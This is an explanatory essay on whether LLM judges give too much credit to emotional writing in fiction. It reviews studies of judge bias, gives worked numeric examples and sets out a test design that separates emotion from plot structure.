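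Ten short English stories by one model are too little evidence for Klinge and colleagues' claim that kitsch is an almost necessary result of current training. The model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, several generations behind current models, and sentimentality may vary between generations. *this last pain graveyard*, a first-hand account of writing poetry with GPT models, describes a change from early models' dark and creative verse to "Hallmark blandness & sentimentality", followed by a recovery in late 2024 and 2025. If this one writer's impression is accurate, the sentimentality came from particular ways of training and was not inevitable.

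### The trouble with treating melodrama as a sign of AI

In *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, Ghosal (2026) objects to the habit of linking emotional excess with machine writing. The essay responds to a dispute over "The Serpent in the Grove", a story by a Trinidadian author. It won the Commonwealth Short Story competition, and many people claimed it was AI-generated. In *The New Yorker*, Katy Waldman wrote that the story embodied the clichés of "postcolonial melodrama" and speculated that the author had asked a model for prizewinning postcolonial fiction.

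Ghosal replies that Western critics have long called postcolonial and queer writing melodramatic when it departs from minimalism. A minimalist can leave feelings and history unstated because the intended readers know the culture or will make the effort to learn about it. Writers from marginalized communities can't count on such readers, so some spell out more, and critics dismiss the result as excessive. Ghosal argues that if a model asked for postcolonial fiction does produce melodrama, it is only applying the critics' own classification.

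This objection doesn't contradict the votes in the kitsch study, where readers compared stories without being told who wrote them. But it does affect how to correct a biased judge, because a developer who penalized open emotion to offset a suspected bias would also lower the scores of people who write in these traditions.

Ghosal also doubts that models can produce melodramatic excess, and describes their prose as "emotionally flat". The readers who found GPT-4o's stories more emotionally charged seem to disagree. Both could be right if a story relies on one strong, familiar emotion and hardly varies it. In the visual novels without a planned arc, about 85% of sentences had nearly neutral valence, which fits Ghosal's description. However, Xia and colleagues didn't score any human-written novels for comparison.

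### What voters reward on Arena

Human votes can also reward emotion. In an undated analysis of models from early 2025, Arena tested whether an expressive tone improves a chatbot's rank. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the tone of the replies, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and how pleasant the topic was. Arena then added the labels and the number of emojis to a logistic regression that already included length and formatting. In one line, for replies by models A and B:

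- Log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + Σ γₖ × (feature k of A's reply − feature k of B's reply)

Each γ is the estimated effect of one feature, such as a very positive tone. The adjusted ranking orders the models by their strengths after the regression accounts for these features. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in that ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

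Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer one that does.

These win rates are not adjusted for anything else. Arena warns that the data are observational, so even the regression can't show that tone caused the votes. Better models may write more cheerfully, or certain models may be good at handling the requests that invite enthusiasm. If quality and tone go together, the adjustment could also take away credit that a model deserves.

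The labels also mix valence with arousal. "Very positive" means extremely enthusiastic and excited, so a warm, quiet reply would probably count only as "positive". The labels describe a chatbot's manner towards the user rather than the emotion in a story, so they can't show how people would vote on two stories about grief.

In the tests on factual answers, most LLM judges rated an emotional answer less favorably even when it was cheerful, while voters on Arena seem to like cheerfulness. A developer who trained one model on those judges' verdicts and another on the votes might push the two models' tones in opposite directions.

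### How a small preference reverses a ranking

An invented example shows how an extra preference for emotion changes a ranking. Suppose story A has a quality of 7.0 and an emotional intensity of 1, while story B has a quality of 6.5 and an intensity of 3. "Quality" here is the score readers would give, which already includes whatever credit they think the emotion deserves. A judge adds another 0.4 points per unit of intensity:

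- Story A: 7.0 + 0.4 × 1 = 7.4
- Story B: 6.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.7

The judge ranks B first, although readers prefer A by half a point. B is two units more intense, so any extra weight above 0.25 on intensity would produce this ranking. The same judge would always rank two stories of equal intensity correctly, so a benchmark made up mostly of such pairs would make it look accurate.

Grading more stories doesn't solve the problem. Random errors cancel out in a model's average score, but this error would remain if one model consistently wrote more intense stories. A model whose stories averaged two units higher in intensity would gain 0.8 points no matter how many stories the judge read.

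The weight of 0.4 is an assumption, and even its sign is uncertain for fiction. If a judge that dislikes emotional tone subtracted 0.4 points per unit instead, A would score 6.6 and B 5.3. The order would be right, but the gap would be 1.3 points instead of 0.5. Researchers have shown that tone changes many verdicts on factual answers, and that adjusting human votes for tone moves chatbots up or down a leaderboard. They haven't yet shown that changing emotion alone reorders a leaderboard for fiction.

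### Choosing the best of many drafts

A developer can also have a model write several drafts and keep the one that the judge scores highest. This favors whatever the judge overvalues, and the effect grows with the number of drafts.

Suppose the same judge chooses among drafts whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 and whose intensity varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen draft differs from an average one as follows:

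| Drafts | Gain in quality, unbiased judge | Gain in quality, biased judge | Gain in intensity, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The biased judge still improves the stories, so a developer who looked only at quality would see the method working. But the stories would also become more intense, which nobody had asked for.

The number of drafts can distort a comparison even when the judge is fair. Xia and colleagues based the judges' scores in their main comparison on the three highest-scoring routes through each novel, so that producing many average routes wouldn't lower a system's score. But the full system produced 226 routes, while the version with one arc produced 94 and the system with no arc 99. The full system's best three therefore came from about twelve or thirteen routes per novel, and the others' from five or six. Some of the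 full system's lead in empathy could come from having more routes to choose from.

### Training a model on the judge's preferences

Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, but training changes what it writes. A developer could collect a judge's verdicts on many pairs of stories and fit a reward model r to them, usually with this formula:

- Probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

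If the more intense story wins more often than its quality deserves, the reward model will predict the verdicts better if it scores intense stories higher. Training a writing model to increase the reward then makes intense stories more likely. If the developer repeats the process with the new model's stories, they could become even more intense.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence covers only parts of the chain. No study found so far has trained a writer on a judge with a known emotional preference and measured the emotion in its stories before and after.

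*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) offers some evidence that preference data can shape the fiction models write. Of 20,000 stories generated with four current models, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including names such as Elias and Mara and professions such as clockmaker. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models first learn from, but they occur in preference data that all four models probably used. Stories of this kind are rare even in that data, so a small amount of it may have had a large effect. Hamilton and Mimno traced the words to the data but did not retrain a model to test whether the data caused the pattern. A preference for grief would also be much harder to trace than a name.

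Preference data can also come from people, so a reward model trained on votes like those on Arena could learn to favor enthusiasm directly from them. A model's sentimental stories are therefore not evidence that an LLM judge's preferences made it sentimental.

Some evidence also suggests that learning to write a certain way doesn't necessarily lead a model to prefer such writing as a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at different stages of training. Post-training made their writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favored predictable writing as judges. The same could be true of emotion, though the study measured only predictability.

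Post-training also made these judges less likely to prefer an intact story to a scrambled copy of it when asked which was more creative. Before post-training, OLMo-2 chose the intact story 95% of the time and Zephyr 88%. Every later version failed this check. Most tended to choose by position, while Zephyr chose the scrambled story 60% of the time after preference training. The word "creative" seems to have caused the problem, because asking which story was better helped. These are small models, but a developer who used one to reward creativity could end up rewarding nonsense.

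Christoph Heilig's tests found that GPT models gave high ratings to literary nonsense. According to The Star, he said that companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work during development, so this effect and similar ones could pass from one version to the next. If so, models may be learning to produce writing that other models rate highly instead of writing that suits people.

Heilig found the same taste in successive model versions, which fits his explanation. But the versions may share training data and methods, which could produce the same taste without any model grading another. His tests measured only how the models rate text, so they can't show whether the models' own stories have moved towards the kind of writing they rate highly.

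## Designing an evaluation that separates emotion from structure

A developer who wants to know whether a judge would pass a preference for emotional writing on to a writing model must first test the judge on the kind of stories it will grade. The core of the test is the two-by-two design, which combines an intact or broken plot with an emotional or plain telling. Most of the work goes into making those versions comparable and finding out what readers think of them.

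### Deciding which emotional qualities count

Researchers use "empathy" to mean several things. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, it means how well the reader understood the character's emotions. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) defines it as how fully a story understands and conveys the emotional reality of a situation, which is a property of the text. Harel-Canada and colleagues asked readers whether they could empathize with the characters and whether the text had given them new insights about themselves or the world. An emotionally restrained but thoughtful story could do well on the second question.

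*HEART-felt Narratives* (2024) reprints a questionnaire for readers of personal stories that covers a similar range. Its items include "I can see the narrator's point of view" and one about whether the reader felt the same emotions as the narrator. Someone reading about Nora could easily agree with the first but not the second.

For generated fiction, it makes sense to ask about understanding and being moved separately, because an average would hide any difference between them. The designer should also decide in advance which emotions to test. If every emotional edit adds sadness, the result may not apply to joy, because the judge may treat the two emotions differently.

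### How rubric wording builds in the answer

Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, had language models assemble stories, called Frankentexts, mostly from random paragraphs of published books. They had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the results from 1 to 7. They told it to prefer "emotionally charged expression" when grading language use, even if rough or fragmented, and to penalize "neat, overly structured, or cinematic arcs" when grading plot. A judge that followed this prompt would reward emotion and might mark down an orderly plot, whatever its own tendencies.

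The scores fit that description. GPT-5's ordinary stories averaged 4.20 and its Frankentexts 5.88, although a separate check by GPT-4.1 rated all of the ordinary stories coherent and only 42% of the Frankentexts. When Pham and colleagues removed the connecting language from Gemini 2.5 Pro's Frankentexts, leaving only the copied fragments, the score fell from 4.21 to 2.88, so the removal did affect the judge's score. But Gemini's ordinary stories, all of which passed the coherence check, scored only 3.18.

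The wording about emotion may not be the cause. The prompt also asks for surprise and originality, and Frankentexts are largely human prose. Three readers who compared 20 of Gemini's Frankentexts with its ordinary stories also preferred the Frankentexts, most clearly for their language. To find out how much the wording matters, one could remove "emotionally charged" from the prompt and grade the same stories again.

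The rubric in *The Missing Coefficients* pulls the other way. Its empathy scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the characters have no discernible emotional life.
- 1: the story only names or asserts emotions.
- 2: the reader understands the characters' feelings at the main turns, but not consistently.
- 3: the reader follows their feelings throughout, based on what they do, say and notice.

Adding "heartbroken" to Nora's walk could therefore lower the score under this rubric but raise it under the other two. The table shows the likely effects.

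| Criterion | Grief named ("heartbroken") | Grief implied by the list |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, 1 to 5 | May rise, because the emotion is easier to understand | High only if the reader infers it |
| Empathy in *The Missing Coefficients*, 0 to 3 | Low if the story does nothing else to convey it | High |
| Language use in Pham and colleagues, 1 to 7 | May rise, more so with stronger words | May get little credit for quiet prose |

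*The Missing Coefficients* also has a separate criterion for telling instead of showing, so a named emotion can lower a story's score twice. One of the study's simulated readers, "Literary", gives all its weight to prose, imagery, showing and restraint, and none to coherence, so a broken plot would not directly lower a story's score with that reader. A judge with those weights could have almost no sensitivity to structure, and the person who set the weights would be responsible.

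For this test, coherence should also be defined narrowly, covering only events, causes and facts, with tone scored separately. The coherence prompt that Pham and colleagues used lists contradictions and missing causes, but also unmotivated shifts of mood. Under that definition, an emotional edit can lower the coherence score without changing any event.

A judge may not apply a rubric even when the rubric is clear. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with pairs of replies written by a language model, one meant to satisfy a rubric and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in 37.7% of 493 valid pairs, changed the wrong way in 17.8% and stayed the same in the rest. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and the texts were conversations, so current judges may do much better on stories. The check is easy to repeat with a dozen stories written to earn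 the top or bottom mark on each criterion, and a judge that doesn't score the two groups differently isn't ready for subtler edits.

### Making the edits and checking them with people

Nora's passage shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Deleting her father's list breaks the plot, but it also removes most of the grief. A better edit keeps the list and has Nora buy batteries, soap and a map. Her father's note to himself is still there, but it no longer explains her purchases. Even this edit removes some of the emotion, because it is moving that she buys exactly what he had planned to buy, and only readers can judge how much is lost.

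An editor can write the versions by hand, which is slow but easier to control, or have a model write them. A model asked to make a broken story sadder may also repair the plot, so the instructions should forbid this. One of the rewriting prompts in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a similar rule for mathematics. The model must improve the formatting of a solution but keep its steps and any errors.

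Models also leave their own habits in whatever they rewrite. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, deals with this by rewriting twice. For an emotional story, a model first writes a plain version and then makes that version emotional again. The researcher compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

- Effect of emotion = score of the emotional second rewrite − score of the plain first rewrite

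If the model tends to smooth out dialogue, for instance, it will do so in both versions. The researchers tested this on sentiment in film reviews and chatbot replies, and got noticeably different estimates than a single rewrite gave. The method works only if the model's habits affect the score about equally in both rewrites. A neutral rewrite of each story, which CALM lacked, is a useful extra control.

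People should then check every edit without knowing its purpose. For each pair of versions, they can answer four questions:

- Which version is more emotional?
- Does every event still have a cause?
- Is one version harder to follow?
- Is one version better written, apart from its emotion and plot?

An emotional edit passes if the checkers agree on the first question and find no consistent difference on the others. A structural edit should change the answer to the second question and leave the emotion about equal. Asking whether a version is harder to follow fills a gap in CALM's checks. The designer should discard failed edits before the judge sees any of them, because it is tempting to keep edits that gave interesting scores.

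### Running the judge

To measure the two sensitivities, researchers should have the judge score each version in its own fresh prompt, because showing all four together could reveal what the test is about. The original stories should score well below the maximum so that the other versions have room to score higher.

Pairwise comparison is a useful second test, but each pair has to appear in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the better of two texts, with 1,200 pairs shown in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, reversing its preference, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, about the rate expected from random choice. Lukassen and colleagues found that order had little effect on the 2026 judges, but in their pairs one answer was clearly better. Two versions of the same story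 may be as close in quality as two summaries, so order could affect which one a judge picks.

Allowing ties helps, as long as the results distinguish a tie in both orders from a tie in only one. For training data, *The Missing Coefficients* keeps only the pairs where the judge picks the same winner in both orders. That is reasonable, but doing the same in a test removes the close cases and makes the judge look more decisive than it is. The test results should include the share of contradictory verdicts.

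Repeated runs show how much a judge varies on identical input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran 50 trials, whereas the earlier bias studies it discusses mostly used one. After a few runs of each story, though, adding stories improves the estimate more than adding runs. Suppose the score changes vary across stories with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a quarter of that variance is noise between runs. With 40 stories run once each, the standard error of the mean change would be 0.19. Averaging five runs of each story would reduce it only to 0.17, while running 80 stories once each would reduce it to 0.13.

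### What an average change of 0.9 points shows

Suppose a judge scores 40 stories out of 10 before and after an emotional edit. The average change is +0.9, with a standard deviation of 1.2:

- Standard error = 1.2 / √40 = 0.19
- 95% interval = 0.9 ± 2.02 × 0.19, or roughly 0.5 to 1.3

The multiplier is 2.02 instead of the usual 1.96 because a sample of 40 is fairly small. The interval excludes zero by a wide margin, so one can conclude that these edits raise this judge's scores on stories of this kind. If the edits passed the human check and a neutral rewrite made little difference, emotion is the most plausible cause.

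Without readers' ratings for comparison, one can't conclude that the judge overrates emotion, because the emotional edits may have improved the stories enough to justify the 0.9 increase. A drop of only 0.6 after the structural edits also wouldn't show that emotion affects the judge's scores more than structure does, since those edits may have been milder.

Individual stories varied around the average. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about nine of the 40 stories lost points when they became more emotional. Those nine would be worth reading, because they might be comedies or stories that were already sad enough. The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling stories, so another judge, editor or rubric could give a result well outside it.

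Readers might not notice a change of 0.9 out of 10. Li and colleagues had ten people rate suspense and humor at successive points in stories, and compared their ratings with a model's. When the model's scores for two points differed by less than 10 out of 100, it was hard to detect any difference in the readers' responses. A change of 0.9 is just within that range. The comparison is loose because those ratings covered different moments in one story, not two versions of it, but it is a good reason to decide beforehand how large a change would matter.

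### Comparing with readers

Readers should use the same rubric as the judge, and each reader should see only one version of a story. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, three people rated each story, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.34 for empathy and 0.29 for coherence, where 1 would be perfect. The standard formula for adding raters gives the number needed for a better figure:

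- Reliability with k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one rater

A reliability of 0.34 for empathy with three raters means that a single rater's reliability is about 0.15. Reaching 0.8 would take about 24 raters per story for empathy and 30 for coherence. If 30 raters judged each of 40 stories in four versions, the study would need 4,800 ratings. These would cost about $1,300 at the $0.28 per story that the original study paid, and expert raters would cost far more. An average over 40 stories needs fewer raters per story because individual errors partly cancel out, but claims about single stories need the full 24 or 30.

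Readers agree less when stories are closely matched. The readers that Harel-Canada and colleagues recruited agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.72, but alpha was only 0.07 for the pairs of stories by newer models in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*. Four of the five readers in the original study also reported fatigue, although none believed it had much effect on their ratings. Short batches are a simple precaution against it.

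Suppose the readers' results, added to the judge's, look like this:

| Average change in score (95% interval) | Judge | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional edit | +0.9 (0.5 to 1.3) | +0.7 (0.2 to 1.2) |
| Structural edit | −0.6 (−1.0 to −0.2) | −2.0 (−2.5 to −1.5) |

The judge's scores moved more for emotion than for structure, while the readers' scores moved more for structure. The judge gave the emotional edits only 0.2 points more than readers did, and the interval for that difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so there is no good evidence here that it overrates emotion. Its clear fault is that it deducts 1.4 points too few for a broken plot. A developer who saw only the judge's scores might try to make it less sensitive to emotion, which would not correct how it scores broken plots.

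Any ranking based on the judge's scores should therefore include both sensitivities alongside the readers' figures, as well as the rubric, the judge's exact version and the number of discarded edits. A later user can then tell whether the test covered stories like their own. This matters because good agreement with readers may not carry over to new stories, as happened with the judge for the Psychological Depth Scale.

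### Reasoning, separate scores and panels

The evidence that reasoning helps a judge comes mostly from other tasks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning on a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and used less than twice the computation. It also made the 4B model's verdicts more consistent when the researchers swapped the answers or added distractions, such as a claim about what most people believe. Consistency was roughly 91% with reasoning and 85% without.

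Jayarao and colleagues tested six distractions, none of them emotional, and did not include story grading among their tasks. Lukassen and colleagues did test an emotional tone, on factual answers, and found that brief reasoning made no visible difference. Jayarao and colleagues also found an exception on safety questions, where a detailed rubric helped the 4B model more than reasoning did (95% accuracy against 88%). They attribute this to the specific rules involved in such questions. Grading fiction to a house standard might be similar, though nobody seems to have checked.

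Scoring each criterion separately, which has been tried on stories, can reveal when a judge detects a contradiction but gives it little weight in the overall grade. It doesn't ensure that the scores are independent. The judge in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* scored five criteria and favored the reasoning models on all of them, from 82.5% of comparisons for narrative complexity to 95.8% for engagement. Some overlap is normal. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, the average correlation between readers' scores on different criteria was about 0.41 (Kendall's tau). The test is therefore whether an emotional edit raises the judge's coherence score while leaving the readers' coherence score unchanged.

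A panel of judges cancels out individual biases but not shared ones. The judge in the psychological depth study combined five configurations, and all five favored the reasoning models, by 77.5 to 96.3%. In one pair of stories, all five preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's on every criterion, while only two of the seven readers preferred it overall. Checking whether the judges agreed with each other would not have revealed this difference. The evidence comes from creative writing, but the five configurations used only three models from two families, and a more varied panel might have disagreed more. Models trained to have different characters, like those that Garg compared, could also add variety.

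*VoirDire* (2026) offers a more elaborate way to combine judges. Its controlled test used ten judges and answers to 142 questions. GPT-4 had edited the answers to add either emojis and formatting or references. The test covered neither emotion nor fiction, but a panel could use the same approach with emotional edits, giving less weight to judges whose scores change more than readers' scores do.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

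Some remedies correct the judge's output without changing the judge. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* describes a separate model that checks a verdict for bias and sends its reasoning back so that the judge can reconsider. The researchers tested it with eight judges on four biases, including sentiment. The 8B version raised accuracy by an average of 18.5% and consistency by 10.9%. Because sentiment is an emotional cue, this remedy addresses the problem more directly than most, but the averages don't show how much of the gain came from sentiment. Training judges against biased examples, as Zhou and colleagues did, also covers sentiment but risks teaching the judge to penalize emotion.

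Results vary a lot between judges. Soumik compared nine strategies on five models in *Judging the Judges*. The best one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were too small to be sure of. The main bias in that study was a preference for formatted text over plain prose, which hardly matters for stories.

Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University take a more flexible approach in *Auditing the Judge*. Most methods start from a list of known biases. Theirs, called HuB-J, starts from cases where judges and people disagree, and works in three steps:

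- Look through the disagreements for features that could explain them.
- Take cases where the judge and people agree, add one of those features to an answer, and measure how often the judge changes its verdict.
- Fit a regression to estimate each feature's effect, and remove that effect from the judge's verdicts without retraining it.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the November 2026 version drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, compared with 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. The correction fixed about 31.8% of the preference shifts that the biases caused.

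None of the five features is emotional. A professional tone comes closest, and it may be partly the absence of emotion. "Narrative structure" is a way of presenting an answer, so its 7.9% doesn't measure how a judge responds to plot. The news report mentions no test on fiction.

The method would suit fiction well because it doesn't assume that emotion is the problem. A researcher could collect pairs of stories on which a judge and readers disagree, and see whether emotion, sentence length or something else distinguishes the stories the judge prefers from those readers prefer. Finding enough clear disagreements would be difficult, since readers often disagree with one another about stories. The clear cases might also be unusual, such as stories with obvious faults.

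### When a correction penalizes good writing

Arena's regression adjusts votes for tone, and a developer could adjust a judge's scores for emotional intensity in the same way. This too risks removing deserved credit, since a story is often moving because it is good. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that if agreement with people is the goal, corrections should be relative to human preferences. For fiction, that means removing only the credit a judge gives for emotion beyond what readers would give.

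Even an evaluation designed to separate emotion from structure can go wrong. Of three invented stories, A has a plot that supports its emotion, B has the same amount of emotion but a plot that doesn't support it, and C is a good story told with restraint.

| Story | Intensity | Readers | Judge | Judge after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, earned emotion | 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| B, unearned emotion | 4 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
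| C, quiet | 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The judge scores A and C exactly as readers do but scores B 1.8 points too high. It therefore overrates the two intense stories, A and B, by an average of 0.9 points. These stories are three units more intense than C, so a regression on intensity estimates an excess of 0.3 points per unit. Correcting for this subtracts 0.9 points from both A and B, which rightly puts C ahead of B but also puts C ahead of A, the story readers liked best.

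The regression fails because it uses only the amount of emotion, while the judge's error depends on whether the plot supports that emotion. The two-by-two test can show whether an emotional telling raises the judge's score more when the plot is broken. If it does, the correction should apply only to stories whose plots don't support their emotion, which requires a reliable way to identify them. The empathy scale in *The Missing Coefficients* is a possible starting point, because it separates emotions that a story merely names from those grounded in what the characters do.

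But a correction based on that scale would also penalize stories from the openly emotional traditions that Ghosal defends. Before using any correction, a developer should test it on stories that readers found both openly emotional and good. If those stories drop in the ranking, the judge was more accurate without the correction, at least for that kind of writing.
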